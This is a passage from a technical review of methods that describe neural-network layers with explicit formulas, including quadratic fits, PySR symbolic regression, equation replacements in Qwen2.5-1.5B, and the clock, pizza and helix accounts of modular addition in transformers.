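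Having a formula for all inputs is a real advantage here, because the clean data hardly revealed the change. However, detecting the change required an earlier version of the model for comparison, and the score gives weight to inputs that look like random noise and never occur in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also say their experiments provide better evidence that the method detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible.

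The method extends to several layers, but the polynomial's degree doubles with each bilinear layer. The number of coefficients grows exponentially with the degree, so the calculation is done layer by layer, without writing them all out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied the method to a language model with two layers of polynomial attention and no feed-forward layers. The method does not work for SwiGLU models. Tarasov and colleagues count only three substantive works on tensor methods for interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues. Another, TensorLens, represents a whole transformer as a single tensor, but that tensor depends on the input, so it does not give one polynomial for all texts.

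### Failed fits in GPT-2 Small

Balogh's second paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, seems to contradict the good results for quadratics. Besides the cluster fits in the previous section, Balogh fitted single polynomials of degree two to seven to the error left by a linear map, using the tenth of the tokens where that error was largest. On held-out tokens, R² never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11. Balogh concludes that the layers make on/off decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing, rather than computing a smooth function.

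Belrose and Rigg scored the whole output, including the part that a linear function already explains, while Balogh scored only what the linear fit leaves over. If a linear map explains 70% of the variance and a polynomial explains 6% of the rest, the total is still about 72%. This difference accounts for only part of the gap between the two results. A quadratic explains 88% of what the linear fit leaves over for a ReLU neuron that is on for half of its inputs, 57% for one that is on for 10%, and 28% for one that is on for 2.3%. A layer whose nonlinearity comes mainly from rarely active neurons would therefore score much lower on Balogh's measure, even with Gaussian inputs.

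Balogh also made the task harder by choosing the tokens with the largest remainders, where the linear map is most wrong. These tokens may have little in common. Belrose and Rigg averaged over all their samples, most of which were probably easier.

Belrose and Rigg could also generate as many samples as they wanted, and their quadratic used all 784 pixels. Balogh had about 7,000 tokens for each fit and reduced the inputs to 50 dimensions, which may discard dimensions that the nonlinearity depends on. A digit classifier is also a much simpler function than a layer of a language model.

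Balogh does not say which products of inputs the polynomial fits included. A complete polynomial of degree seven in 50 variables has about 264 million coefficients, far too many to fit to 7,000 tokens. For cubics in layer 9, R² was 0.039 with 10 dimensions and 0.038 with 100, although a complete cubic would grow from 286 to 176,851 coefficients, which would normally change the result. The fits may have left out most products of different inputs. If so, they could not have represented an interaction such as the one between negation and sentiment.

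Balogh's results are good evidence that a low-degree polynomial in the main input directions does not describe the hardest tokens, but they do not rule out a quadratic in all directions that works for most text. For a classic layer, a first test that takes little compute would be to replace each neuron's GELU with its best quadratic, run the model on real text, and compare the perplexity with that after a linear replacement and after deletion. None of these studies ran this test on a language model.

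## Short equations found by symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches over mathematical expressions for one that is short and fits the data well. It does not fix the form of the expression in advance, unlike a quadratic fit, which has millions of coefficients when there are thousands of inputs. Symbolic regression has recovered several laws of physics from measurements. To describe a layer, one records the layer's inputs and outputs and uses them as the data.

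### How PySR searches

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program that many researchers use for symbolic regression. PySR stores each expression as a tree. Each operator, such as + or sin, is a node whose branches lead to its inputs, and each variable or constant is a node at the end of a branch. By default, PySR measures an expression's complexity by its number of nodes, so x₀·(x₀·9.14) + sin(x₄)·(−4.91) has a complexity of ten: three multiplications, one addition, one sine, two constants and three variables.

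With the default settings in Cranmer's paper, the search runs as follows.

1. PySR creates 40 populations of 1,000 random expressions with three nodes each, such as x₁ + 3.2.
2. It draws 12 expressions from a population for a tournament. The fittest wins with probability 0.9. If it does not win, the next fittest has the same chance, and so on.
3. PySR copies the winner and mutates the copy, for example by changing a constant, swapping an operator, or adding or deleting part of the tree. In 1% of cases it holds two tournaments instead and exchanges branches between the winners, which is known as crossover.
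4. The new expression replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest instead of the worst helps to keep a population from settling on one form too early.
5. After 300,000 of these steps, PySR simplifies all the expressions, fits their constants with a standard numerical optimiser, and copies some expressions from one population to another.

PySR simplifies expressions only occasionally because a useless expression can be a step towards a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. For the same reason, early in each round PySR accepts many mutations that worsen the fit, and it accepts fewer later.

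PySR scores each expression by its error and by how many recent expressions have the same complexity. It penalizes expressions whose complexity is already common, so the search keeps working on short and long expressions at once. PySR also records the most accurate expression it has seen at each complexity, a list called the Pareto front.

The number of nodes is only a rough measure of how readable an expression is. Tan and colleagues point out that sin(sin(x)) is no more complex than x + 2 by this count. PySR's *Features and Options* describes how users can give each operator its own complexity, limit an expression's total size, or restrict what an operator may contain, for instance by allowing only a single constant or variable in an exponent.

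Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine historical laws, including Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law. Each program had up to an hour on eight processor cores and five attempts per law. PySR found seven of the laws in every attempt but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts, while the next best program succeeded in 22. Cranmer developed both PySR and the benchmark. Each law has at most a few variables.

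### Choosing one equation from the front

A front usually contains a dozen or more equations, and someone has to pick one. SymTorch's *Pruning Demo* shows how PySR does this in a case with a known answer. SymTorch is a software library by Tan and two co-authors that runs PySR on parts of a neural network. The demo trains a small ReLU network on 9,000 points with five inputs between 0 and 1. Apart from some noise, the data follow the rule

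y = 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin(x₄)

During training, the program cuts the outputs of the network's first part from 32 to two, and a linear layer combines those two. Each remaining output should therefore be a mixture of x₀² and sin(x₄). The table shows part of the Pareto front for one of these outputs. In this demo, a sine counts as three nodes and a constant as two.

| Complexity | Equation | Loss | Score |
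|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.66x₀ − 5.62x₄ | 0.8723 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 9.02x₀² − 4.38x₄ | 0.0166 | 1.98 |
| 13 | 9.14x₀² + x₄(x₄ − 5.19) | 0.00340 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 9.14x₀² − 4.91 sin(x₄) | 0.00329 | 0.03 |
| 17 | the same form with a constant added | 0.00309 | 0.06 |
| 19 | 9.05x₀(x₀ + 0.026x₄) − 4.99 sin(x₄) | 0.00256 | 0.09 |

The score measures how much the loss falls for each added node, compared with the next shorter equation on the front:

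score = ln(previous loss / loss) / (complexity − previous complexity)

The equation at complexity 11 has the highest score on the front, ln(0.8723 / 0.0166) / 2 = 1.98. By default, however, PySR selects the highest-scoring equation among those whose loss is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the front. The lowest loss is 0.00223, at complexity 30, so the limit is 0.00334. This excludes the equation at complexity 11, and PySR selects the one at complexity 19.

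The equation at complexity 14 has the right form and is also below the limit. Its score is low only because the equation before it is almost as accurate, so PySR instead picks an equation with a spurious term, 0.23x₀x₄. The resulting error is small. Substituting the chosen equations for both outputs into the linear layer gives about 2.57x₀² − 1.28 sin(x₄), plus two small terms that mix x₀ and x₄.

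The choice between the equations of complexity 13 and 14 matters more. Between 0 and 1 a sine looks much like a parabola, so the two equations fit the data about equally well. But at x₄ = 3, the sine term is −0.69 and the parabola is −6.56. Equations with nearly the same loss can therefore give very different predictions outside the range of the data.

### Why the search needs few variables

Suppose an expression contains n operators, each an addition or a multiplication, and n + 1 variables or constants. If all constants count as one symbol and there are v variables, the number of ways to write such an expression is

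C(n) · 2ⁿ · (v + 1)ⁿ⁺¹

where C(n), the nth Catalan number, counts the possible shapes of the tree. For five operators, C(5) is 42 and the expression has 11 nodes.

| Variables | Expressions with 11 nodes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 980 thousand |
| 32 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| 1,536 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| 4,096 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

Many of these are equivalent, such as a + b and b + a, and an evolutionary search does not have to try them all. But one round of PySR with the settings above makes only about 12 million attempts.

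The table understates the problem because it keeps the expression length fixed. A function that depends on all its variables needs a longer expression as the number of variables grows. An expression that uses each of 32 variables once has 63 nodes, and there are about 8 × 10^60 such expressions. A layer also has many outputs, and SymTorch runs a separate search for each one.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, proposed using a neural network to split the search into smaller ones. Their example is a number z that depends on a series of 100 measurements, each with five values:

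z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀))

If there are a billion candidates for f and a billion for g, a direct search has to consider 10^18 combinations. Training a network with separate parts for f and g, and then fitting an equation to each part, reduces the search to two billion candidates. The method works only if the network's parts match the structure of the problem.

### Force laws from graph networks

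Cranmer and colleagues applied this idea to simulated particles that attract or repel each other. They used a graph network containing two small feed-forward networks. The first computes a vector, called a message, for each pair of particles. The second calculates a particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages that arrive at it. This design resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The researchers trained the graph network only on accelerations, without giving it the forces.

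The messages nevertheless have to be forces in disguise, if the network is accurate and its messages have as many components as space has dimensions. Write a(e) for the acceleration that the network computes from a total message e, and ignore mass. Forces add up, so two particles that send the messages e₁ and e₂ must together produce

a(e₁ + e₂) = a(e₁) + a(e₂)

This makes *a* linear. If *a* is also invertible, each message is a linear transformation of the true force, for example a rotated and stretched version.

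Cranmer and colleagues fitted the most important message components as linear combinations of the true forces, and the quality of the fit depended strongly on the number of components. With 100 unconstrained components, R² was at most 0.036 in all eight simulations. With two or three, one for each dimension of the simulated space, it was at least 0.947. A penalty on large messages gave values of at least 0.977 in six simulations but almost zero in the two with charged particles. Cranmer and colleagues write that the penalty produced the highest correlations, but by their figures the messages with two or three components did better overall.

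Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with SymTorch in two dimensions, for springs, charged particles, and forces proportional to 1/r and 1/r². They also added a variant that starts with 100 message components and gradually removes all but two. For the spring, the search on a network with two components found the message

(1/r − 0.9995) · (1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

where r is the distance between the particles, and Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts. The true force has the components (1/r − 1)Δx and (1/r − 1)Δy, up to a constant factor, so the message is a mixture of the two, as the derivation predicts. With either the narrow or the pruned messages, the search found the right form for all four forces, sometimes with an extra constant or one direction missing. The unconstrained networks predicted accelerations about as well in three of the four cases, but the search failed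 on some of their messages. A network can therefore predict well without containing a function that the search can find.

Tan and colleagues supplied much of the structure themselves by giving PySR the variables Δx, Δy and r instead of raw positions, and the true laws were short. They also fitted equations to a network that learned from ten data points how heat spreads along a rod. The search recovered the correct solution when training had penalised violations of the heat equation, but not when an identical network had trained on the data alone. They cite a 2025 study by Vafa and others in which transformers trained on planetary orbits predicted those orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on the predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's.

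An equation can have the form of the true law without describing the network faithfully. For one message in a pruned 1/r² network, the chosen equation had the right form, m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ plus a constant. Its loss was 0.0128, compared with 0.0888 for the best constant. If the loss is mean squared error, PySR's default, the equation leaves about 14% of the message's variance unexplained. Cranmer and colleagues also fitted a new formula to a network that predicted the density of dark matter, and they report that equations from their method generalised to unfamiliar data better than the networks did. This is useful for physics, but it means that the equations behave differently from the networks on such data, whereas a faithful description would reproduce the networks' mistakes too.

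### Equations in place of a language model's layers

Tan and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each feed-forward layer has 1,536 inputs, 1,536 outputs and 8,960 SwiGLU neurons. To make the search feasible, they reduced the inputs to 32 components and the outputs to 8 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They then used PySR to search for eight equations per layer, using 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia text.

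This description uses 64,512 numbers for the two sets of directions and the averages, 640 times fewer than the layer's 41.3 million weights, and the equations add little to that. But the search took seven to eight hours for three layers on a laptop processor, or about 19 minutes per equation. At that speed, finding equations for all 1,536 outputs of one layer would take about 20 days, even with only 32 inputs.

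Tan and colleagues replaced up to ten layers, starting with those that raised perplexity least when replaced alone. One control compressed the inputs and outputs in the same way but kept the original layer in between, and the other skipped the layer. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity from its original value of 10.79.

| Layers changed | Equations | Compression only | Layer skipped |
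|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues write in one place that the equations do better than compression alone, and in another that the two degrade the model by nearly the same amount. Each statement fits part of the table, where the two are almost equal for up to three replaced layers and the equations are clearly better from four on. When the researchers replaced each of the 28 layers alone, the equations did better in 14 cases. In an earlier version of the paper, they replaced layers 7, 14 and 21 together, and the equations did slightly worse than compression, with an increase of 3.14 compared with 3.11.

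The equations' advantage when many layers are replaced may come from responding less strongly to distorted inputs, and so passing on smaller errors, and probably not from greater accuracy. Compressing ten layers did more damage than skipping ten, so by then the original layers were responding badly to the distorted inputs. Equations can also cause much larger errors than compression. Compressing layer 1 raised perplexity by 4.8, but replacing it with equations raised perplexity by 1,982. The most likely explanation is that PySR could use 1/x and exponentials, which can produce enormous values for inputs unlike those in the sample.

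Comparing the equations with skipping the layer gives a better idea of how much they capture. By the measure from the previous section, the equations preserve 21% of the benefit of a single layer and 30% of the benefit of four. In the earlier version, they preserve 49% for layers 7, 14 and 21. The percentages in the newer version are low partly because Tan and colleagues chose layers that could be replaced with little loss in performance, and such layers often contribute little.

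Even these percentages may be too high. Tan and colleagues skipped a layer by replacing it with an identity function, which they treat as removing the layer. Taken literally, an identity function returns the layer's normalised input, which the model then adds to the residual stream. Deleting the layer would add nothing to the stream and might do less damage.

The experiment also did not include a constant or a linear map as a control. The compressed output includes the layer's average output, and adding only that average might account for some of the benefit. A linear map from the 32 input components to the 8 output components has 264 coefficients, which least squares can find in well under a second. Without a comparison to the linear map, one can't tell whether the search found any useful nonlinearity.

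### What an equation in principal components explains

Tan and colleagues presented the replacement mainly as a way to make models faster. Replacing three layers increased speed by about 7%, and replacing ten increased it by 29%. However, with five layers replaced, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 12% slower than the smaller Llama-3.2-1B at the same perplexity, 14.21. This comparison is only rough because the two models split text into different tokens.

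Such an equation explains little because its variables, like those of the toy layer in the first section, have no known meaning. For example, a reader learns very little from seeing that the third output component equals the seventh input component plus a sine. Each principal component is a weighted sum of all 1,536 entries of the input, chosen because the data vary strongly in that direction, and such a direction need not correspond to a concept. The components also depend on the text in the sample, and two with similar variance can come out as different mixtures in another sample.

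One could try to name the components, for example by reading texts in which a component is unusually large. If most of them had clear meanings, the equations would become informative. They would still describe only part of the layer, because they do not depend on the other 1,504 input directions. Tan and colleagues also tested the equations only on the same kind of text used to fit them.

### Equations for a model's arithmetic

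Tan and colleagues avoided the problem of unnamed variables in another experiment by fitting equations to the answers of a whole model. They asked Llama-3.2-1B to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in a string of six binary digits. The inputs to the search were the numbers in the question, and the output was the number in the model's answer. For multiplication, PySR chose

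x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin(x₀)))

The fraction is small for most inputs. For 484 · 726, the equation gives 351,219 instead of 351,384. But the fraction becomes very large when 31.3 sin(x₀) is close to 1.66. With the constants as printed, the equation gives about −264,000 for 132 · 500 instead of 66,000. The sine of a three-digit number in radians is an implausible step in multiplication, so symbolic regression seems to have added the fraction to fit a few wrong answers.

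The correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, but PySR did not choose it. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the equations are weak evidence for the second. In the small demo above, PySR also chose a longer equation over the correct form, even though the network had learned the rule well. For counting, the chosen equation contains only four of the six digits. There are just 64 possible strings, so a complete table of the model's answers would be exact and easier to check.

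These equations describe the behaviour of the whole model together with the program that extracts a number from its reply, so they do not show what each layer does. For some small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have derived formulas for the feed-forward layer itself by hand, as the next section explains.

### One equation for a model's representations

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, also replaced part of a network with an equation, but they started from meaningful variables and fixed the form of the equation in advance. Their method, DISCOVER, treats an input as a set of fillers, such as letters or words, each in a role, such as "first" or "subject". It then tries to reproduce the network's vector for the whole input with

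E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a filler, and each r is a vector for its role. The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Training finds these vectors, the matrix W and the constant b.

The roles let the equation represent the order of the letters. Suppose A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Adding the letters' values without roles would give 4 for both.

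McCoy and colleagues first tested the method on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Each network had an encoder, which turned the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which produced the answer from them. The researchers then gave the decoder vectors from the equation in place of the encoder's. When the roles combined a letter's position from the left and from the right, the decoder produced the whole answer correctly at least 97% of the time on average, for every type of network and task. Accuracy was poor when the roles contained no information about position.

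This success does not come simply from having many parameters. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours gave worse results, although there were 729 of them and only 21 combined positions. The form of the equation is also restrictive. With roles counted from the left, for instance, it requires that

E(QMZ) − E(QS) + E(VS) = E(VMZ)

McCoy and colleagues also applied the method to seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, and report that the equation closely approximates the models' vectors. They could also change a model's behavior by editing the vector. For example, moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made the model behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is evidence of mechanistic fidelity, which the experiment on Qwen did not test.

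However, DISCOVER's equation maps words and their roles directly to a vector built up by many attention and feed-forward layers, whereas a single feed-forward layer maps one vector to another. McCoy and colleagues write that they do not try to explain how the network produces such vectors, and they do not claim that it computes tensor products. The equation covers only the kinds of input for which someone has proposed roles. A good fit also does not prove that the network uses those exact roles, because a richer set of roles can imitate a simpler one. The method might still help describe layers indirectly, by supplying named variables for a layer's input and output.

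### Networks built to be read as formulas

Researchers can also design a network to be easy to convert into an equation, instead of searching for an equation after training. EQL, an early design of this kind, uses operations such as sine and multiplication as its neurons. In Cranmer's benchmark it recovered none of the nine laws, but 29 of its 45 runs failed to produce a usable expression, so the result may be due more to the software than to the idea.

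Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and co-authors introduced in 2024, are a better-known example. They apply a trained curve to each input of a neuron, where an ordinary network would multiply the input by a weight, and the neuron adds up the results. For positive numbers, such a network could multiply x by y by computing exp(ln x + ln y), with a logarithm on each input and an exponential on the sum. After training, one removes the unimportant connections and replaces each remaining curve with a familiar function that has the same shape.

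This works well for small scientific problems that have a short formula. Later in 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang found that ordinary networks with the same size or amount of computation generally did better on images, text and audio, while Kolmogorov–Arnold networks did better only at representing formulas. Large language models still mostly use SwiGLU layers. A Kolmogorov–Arnold layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs would have 16.8 million curves before pruning, so it would be no easier to read.

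## Arithmetic tasks where a formula for the layer was found

The most complete formulas for trained feed-forward layers come from small transformers that learned modular addition. Researchers derived these formulas by hand from the weights and the mathematics of the task, without a search over equations. Large language models also add numbers, but the formulas for their layers are incomplete, and researchers disagree about what the layers do.

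### Modular addition on circles

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with p = 113. The residual stream had 128 entries and the feed-forward layer had 512 ReLU neurons. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to answer the others correctly too.

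The trained network places each number a on several circles, at the points (cos(wa), sin(wa)). The frequency w is 2πk/113 for a whole number k, and this network relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding b then amounts to turning the point by the angle wb, as in the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Attention and the feed-forward layer together compute these products approximately. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

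α₁·cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + α₅·cos(w₅(a + b − c))

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

This formula has ten numbers (five frequencies and five coefficients), while the feed-forward layer alone has 131,072 weights. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on held-out pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula is therefore enough to do the task, but it leaves out some of what the network does.

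Nanda and colleagues also fitted the neurons one at a time. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their quadratics raised the loss by only 3%. These equations are short, and their variables have known meanings, unlike the variables in the previous section's equations for Qwen. However, they don't explain how neurons that only add up their inputs and apply ReLU produce products of sines and cosines.

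### The layer as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) answered this for a simpler network, with p = 59 and attention that always weights both numbers equally. The feed-forward layer then receives the average of two points on each circle. On a clock face, the average of the points at 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, halfway from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 14, which is 2 o'clock, the correct answer. Earlier researchers had named this method the "pizza" algorithm and Nanda's method the "clock", but they had confirmed the doubling only by running the layer on every input.

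The account by Yip and colleagues goes as follows for one frequency w.

1. The average of the two cosines is cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2), and the sines work the same way. The first factor is the length of the averaged vector and w(a + b)/2 is its angle. A negative length does no harm, because it turns the vector by 180 degrees and doubling turns that into a full circle.
2. Each neuron has a phase φ, set by its row of the up projection. Apart from a constant factor, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)].
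3. The neuron contributes to the score of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is double the input phase, a pattern that Yip and colleagues found in the trained weights with an R² above 0.99.
4. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c))

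Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the approximation of the area under the curve. The result can be checked with the substitution θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ, which turns the second cosine into cos(w(c − a − b) + 2θ). ReLU makes the integrand zero except where θ is between −π/2 and π/2, and the sine term cancels by symmetry. This leaves cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over that range, which is 2/3.

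This can be tried on the clock face with eight neurons, whose phases are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°. Let a = 5 and b = 9, so that the length is 0.5 and the angle is 210°. Four neurons are off, and the other four contribute to the score of answer 2 as follows.

| Phase | Activation | Output weight for 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.250 | −0.500 | −0.125 |
| 135° | 0.483 | 0.866 | 0.418 |
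| 180° | 0.433 | 0.500 | 0.217 |
| 225° | 0.129 | −0.866 | −0.112 |

The products add up to 0.398. Multiplying this sum by the width of each rectangle, 2π/8, gives 0.312. The exact value is 0.5 · 2/3 = 0.333, and sixteen evenly spaced neurons would give 0.329. Answers 1 and 3 score 0.263 and 0.278, so answer 2 has the highest score.

Two of the four active neurons lower the score of the correct answer, and none represents "the answer is 2". A workshop version of the work, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), presents this as evidence against the view that neurons are merely switches that detect features. Interpreting each neuron separately as a key and a value would miss the computation.

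### Error bounds and what the integral leaves out

The trained network had four key frequencies. Yip and colleagues measured the integration error for each by trying all inputs and derived an upper bound on it from the weights alone. The curve under the integral has a slope of at most 2, so the height of a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass over the neurons and covers all values of a, b and c. The bound also allows for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

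| Frequency k | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are below 1, the relative error from always predicting zero, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They are calculated as if every rectangle erred in the same direction, whereas in the network the errors mostly cancel.

The integral is also incomplete. It implies that scores shrink with the length |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, but a formula with this factor fits the network's scores less well (R² = 0.86) than the formula without it (R² = 0.98). The factor is a weakness of the algorithm because the average of two opposite points on a clock face is the centre, which has no angle to double. With p = 59 the length is never exactly zero, but it can be as small as 0.027. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly at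 twice their main frequency, which adds to the correct answer's score when the length is small.

The analysis was repeated on 151 networks that differed only in random seed. In 100 of these, every neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and its output. Of those 100, 78 also had clearly doubled phases at all their key frequencies, so about half of the 151 networks showed the full pattern.

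One can also build a layer from the formula without training it. *interpreting modular addition in mlps*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a layer of cosine neurons with random frequencies and phases that was over 95% accurate with 256 neurons and perfectly accurate with 512. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of such a layer giving the right answer approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. Each neuron has separate phases for a and b, and the output phase is their sum, which becomes Yip's doubling when the two are equal. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for layers that use square waves. These proofs show that the formula is sufficient for the task, but a trained network could still use a different method.

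The same trigonometry works for modular multiplication. If p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of a single number modulo p, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. With p = 7, that number can be 3. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 · 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that puts these exponents on circles and adds them there.

Researchers disagree about whether "clock" and "pizza" are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the networks all use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. This matches the role of the five frequencies, none of which determines the answer alone. But the description is more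 abstract than the integral and does not specify how the neurons carry out the algorithm.

### Compact proofs as a test of an explanation

Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest that a good explanation of the network should make the proof shorter. Each of their proofs consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, together with an argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. For any part of the network that the explanation does not cover, the program has to use the worst case.

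Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
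| The same, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs thus gave weaker guarantees. Some proofs approximate the network's attention pattern with a single direction, in which larger numbers score higher. When proof length was fixed, these proofs gave tighter bounds for the networks where the approximation was more accurate.

A correct explanation can still give a weak bound. The proofs in the last two rows of the table rest on the same understanding of the network, but the cruder one takes the worst case of two terms separately, even when both depend on a variable that cannot take both worst-case values at once. Small unexplained errors in several matrices cause a similar problem. Gross and colleagues found that the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. A model with dozens of layers would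 have many more such errors.

These networks had no feed-forward layer, so Yip and colleagues' work was an important extension. Their bounds ignore some smaller terms, so they cover the integration step but not the accuracy of the whole network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. Its new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models, and tries to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that finds sparse features.

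### Trigonometry in pretrained language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalised helix. On the circle with period 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a point.

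GPT-J has a classic feed-forward layer without gates, so Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it for a closer look at the neurons. They selected the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. When they set all other neurons to their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts. They then fitted the value that enters each selected neuron's activation function with

N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_{T,t} · cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

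where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T runs over the four periods. The formula has 27 constants per neuron, compared with 4,096 weights in the neuron's row of the up projection. With the fitted values in place of the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance.

This is a replacement test, and the variables have clear meanings. However, the fitted quantity is a linear function of the layer's input, so a good fit shows that the neurons read helices from the residual stream but does not explain how the layer turns them into new ones. For example, a neuron can only read the terms in a + b if an earlier part of the model has already computed the sum. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, layers 14 to 18 mostly read a and b and build the helix for the sum, while later layers turn that helix into an answer. They suspect that the middle layers use trigonometric identities,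 but could not isolate this computation. The evidence was also weaker for Llama, and they suggest that its gated layers may be the reason.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied similar models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. Their main example was Llama 3 8B, which they tested on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's performance. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its column of the down projection made numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, this neuron and several others each slightly raised the score of 158.

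Nikankin and colleagues defined types of rules, such as "the first number is even", and assigned a neuron to a type if there was enough overlap between the prompts that activated it most and those the rule predicted. They could assign 91% of the selected neurons to a type. Accuracy was 95% before any neurons were removed. Removing all neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the matching prompts, and by less on other prompts.

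The rules describe when a neuron is active but not how strongly, and Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but never replaced them with rules. Their account covers more operations than the helix, but it gives no function that could replace the layer. The rules also don't predict the model's mistakes well. Prompts the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The next section describes learned replacement layers with lookup-table features for addition that resemble these rules.

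### Where the two accounts conflict

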